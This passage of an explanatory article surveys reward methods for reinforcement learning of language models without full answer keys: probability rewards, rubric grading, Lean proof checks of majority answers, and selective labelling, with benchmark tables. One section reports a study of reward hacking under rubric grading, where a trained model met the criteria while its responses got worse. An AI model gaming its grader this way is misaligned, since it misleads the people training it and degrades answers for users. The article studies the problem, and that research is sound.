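| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

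VeriFree also uses fewer computing resources because it doesn't need a second model in memory. It still depends on reference answers, which often come from people. The researchers kept only questions with answers shorter than seven tokens, which are less likely to be paraphrased than long explanations. The results therefore suggest that the comparison program adds little when answers are short, but they don't show how well the method works on long ones.

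RLPR, a related method from 2025, averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. For ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the product is 0.35 and the average is 0.9. If one of those probabilities falls to 0.01, the product drops to 0.004 but the average only to 0.81. Averaging therefore penalises the policy less when it would phrase one part of the answer differently, but also when it makes a single important mistake.

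Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, RLPR's reward would rank a right response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model judge. Probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. Results from different papers are also hard to compare, because the same method gets different scores with different graders.

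### Rubrics

When a task has no single reference answer, as many don't, developers can use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. A judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward depends on the total. Specialists sometimes write the criteria, as physicians did for OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench. Writing them for thousands of training prompts is expensive, so developers often have a language model do it. The model writes better rubrics when it can see a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models trained with rubrics written from reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for models trained with rubrics written without them.

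Grading with a rubric can fail in two ways. Suppose a patient describes a headache and a stiff neck, and one criterion is that the response mentions meningitis. The judge might mark this criterion as met when the response never mentions meningitis, an error that a better judge would fix. Or the response might list meningitis among twenty possible illnesses and not advise the patient to get help. The judge would then be right to mark the criterion as met, but the criterion is a poor one, and a better judge wouldn't fix that.

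Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. According to Gupta and Joshi, they compared a weak judge's verdicts with those of a panel of leading models:

| Rubrics | Criteria wrongly marked as met | Criteria wrongly marked as unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Science | 19.8% | 4.4% |

During training, wrong verdicts made up a growing share of the medical criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met, rising from 39% to 65%. This share did not grow with a strong judge. But even when the strong judge supplied the rewards, other judges that compared whole responses without a rubric preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had apparently learned to meet the criteria in ways that made its responses worse overall.

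This is good evidence that the criteria were at fault, but models made all of these judgements. The panel could share the weak judge's mistakes, and judges without a rubric might prefer a certain style. Ratings by physicians would be more convincing for the medical responses.

The damage also depends on what is wrong with the criteria. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the criteria reduced a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some of them out did much less harm. Reversed criteria train the policy to do the opposite of what their author wanted, whereas omissions leave it without guidance on the missing points.

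### Checking the majority answer in Lean

Majority voting fails because nothing outside the policy can correct a popular mistake. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds an outside check to each group of eight rollouts. A program finds the most common answer, and models translate the problem and this answer into a Lean statement and try to prove it. If Lean accepts a proof, the rollouts with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

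If the proof attempt fails, the answer may be wrong, or the translation or proof search may have failed. The program then uses a fallback reward that favours the more popular of the remaining answers. Suppose five rollouts answer 18, two answer 24 and one answers 20, and the program can't prove 18. With the researchers' settings, GRPO gives each 24 an advantage of about +1.2, the single 20 about −2.3, and each 18 −0.03. Chen and colleagues describe the fallback as penalising the majority, but in this example that penalty is tiny, and the main effect is to promote the second most popular answer.

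They trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems and tested them on nine benchmarks, including maths, programming and general knowledge. The table shows the average scores:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Model judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
| Lean check, zero reward if the proof fails | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
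| Lean check with the fallback | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| True keys | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

With the fallback, the Lean check did about as well as the true keys. But averaged over the three models, the check alone improved on majority voting by only 0.8 points, and the fallback added 1.3 more. The fallback needs the check to detect when a proof has failed. When the researchers rewarded the majority answer after a failed proof, Qwen3-1.7B scored only 28.26, worse than with ordinary majority voting.

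The averages for Qwen2.5-7B are equal, but there are large differences on individual benchmarks. True keys gave the better score on AIME 2024 (18.3% compared with 13.8%), and the Lean check did better on MMLU-Pro (50.0% compared with 45.1%). The paper's maths results for this model are inconsistent. The scores on the five maths benchmarks average 48.4 for the true keys and 46.9 for the Lean check, but a separate summary puts the Lean check 1.5 points ahead.

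The complete Lean procedure is less reliable than the kernel. On the training problems, its precision was 84.5% and its recall 88.0%, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong. Mistakes in translating the problems into Lean are a likely cause. The model judge had lower precision (75.9%) but higher recall (96.1%). The Lean procedure replaces the answer key, but it still uses maths problems, a proof language and a library of definitions that people created.

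Even a weak outside check can help if the program uses it cautiously. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the votes with a tool-based check. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25–39% of the answers this check accepted were right. Giving those answers extra weight in the vote still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding answers that failed the check made results worse.

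### Buying labels for a fifth of the problems

Another option is to obtain true answers for some of the problems and use majority votes for the rest. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first tested whether wrong majority answers cause the collapse. Training remained stable when they excluded the problems with wrong majority answers from the updates. This test explains the collapse, but excluding those problems isn't a practical remedy because it requires knowing which answers are wrong.

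They then compared ways of choosing which problems to label. Random choice still led to collapse. The best method chose the problems where replacing the majority answer with the true key would change the rollouts' advantages most, as measured by the Euclidean distance between the two sets of advantages.

Suppose four rollouts answer 18, three answer 24 and one answers 20. If the key is wrongly set to 18, correcting it to 24 changes the vector of advantages by about 5.3. The correction stops the policy from learning a wrong answer and also reinforces a right one. If four rollouts answer 18 and none of the others is right, the true key makes all the advantages zero. The change is then only 2.8, because the correction removes the wrong signal without reinforcing a right answer.

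The program can't calculate this change before it has the true key. Wang and colleagues therefore trained two small classifiers to predict it from the policy's internal activations, the lengths of its responses and the spread of its answers. One estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the other how much a label would help if it isn't. The program keeps the majority answers that seem reliable, requests labels for the most useful of the rest and leaves the remaining problems out of the update. With labels for 20% of the problems, this method consistently beat majority voting on maths and logic tasks and closed much of the gap to training with all the true keys.
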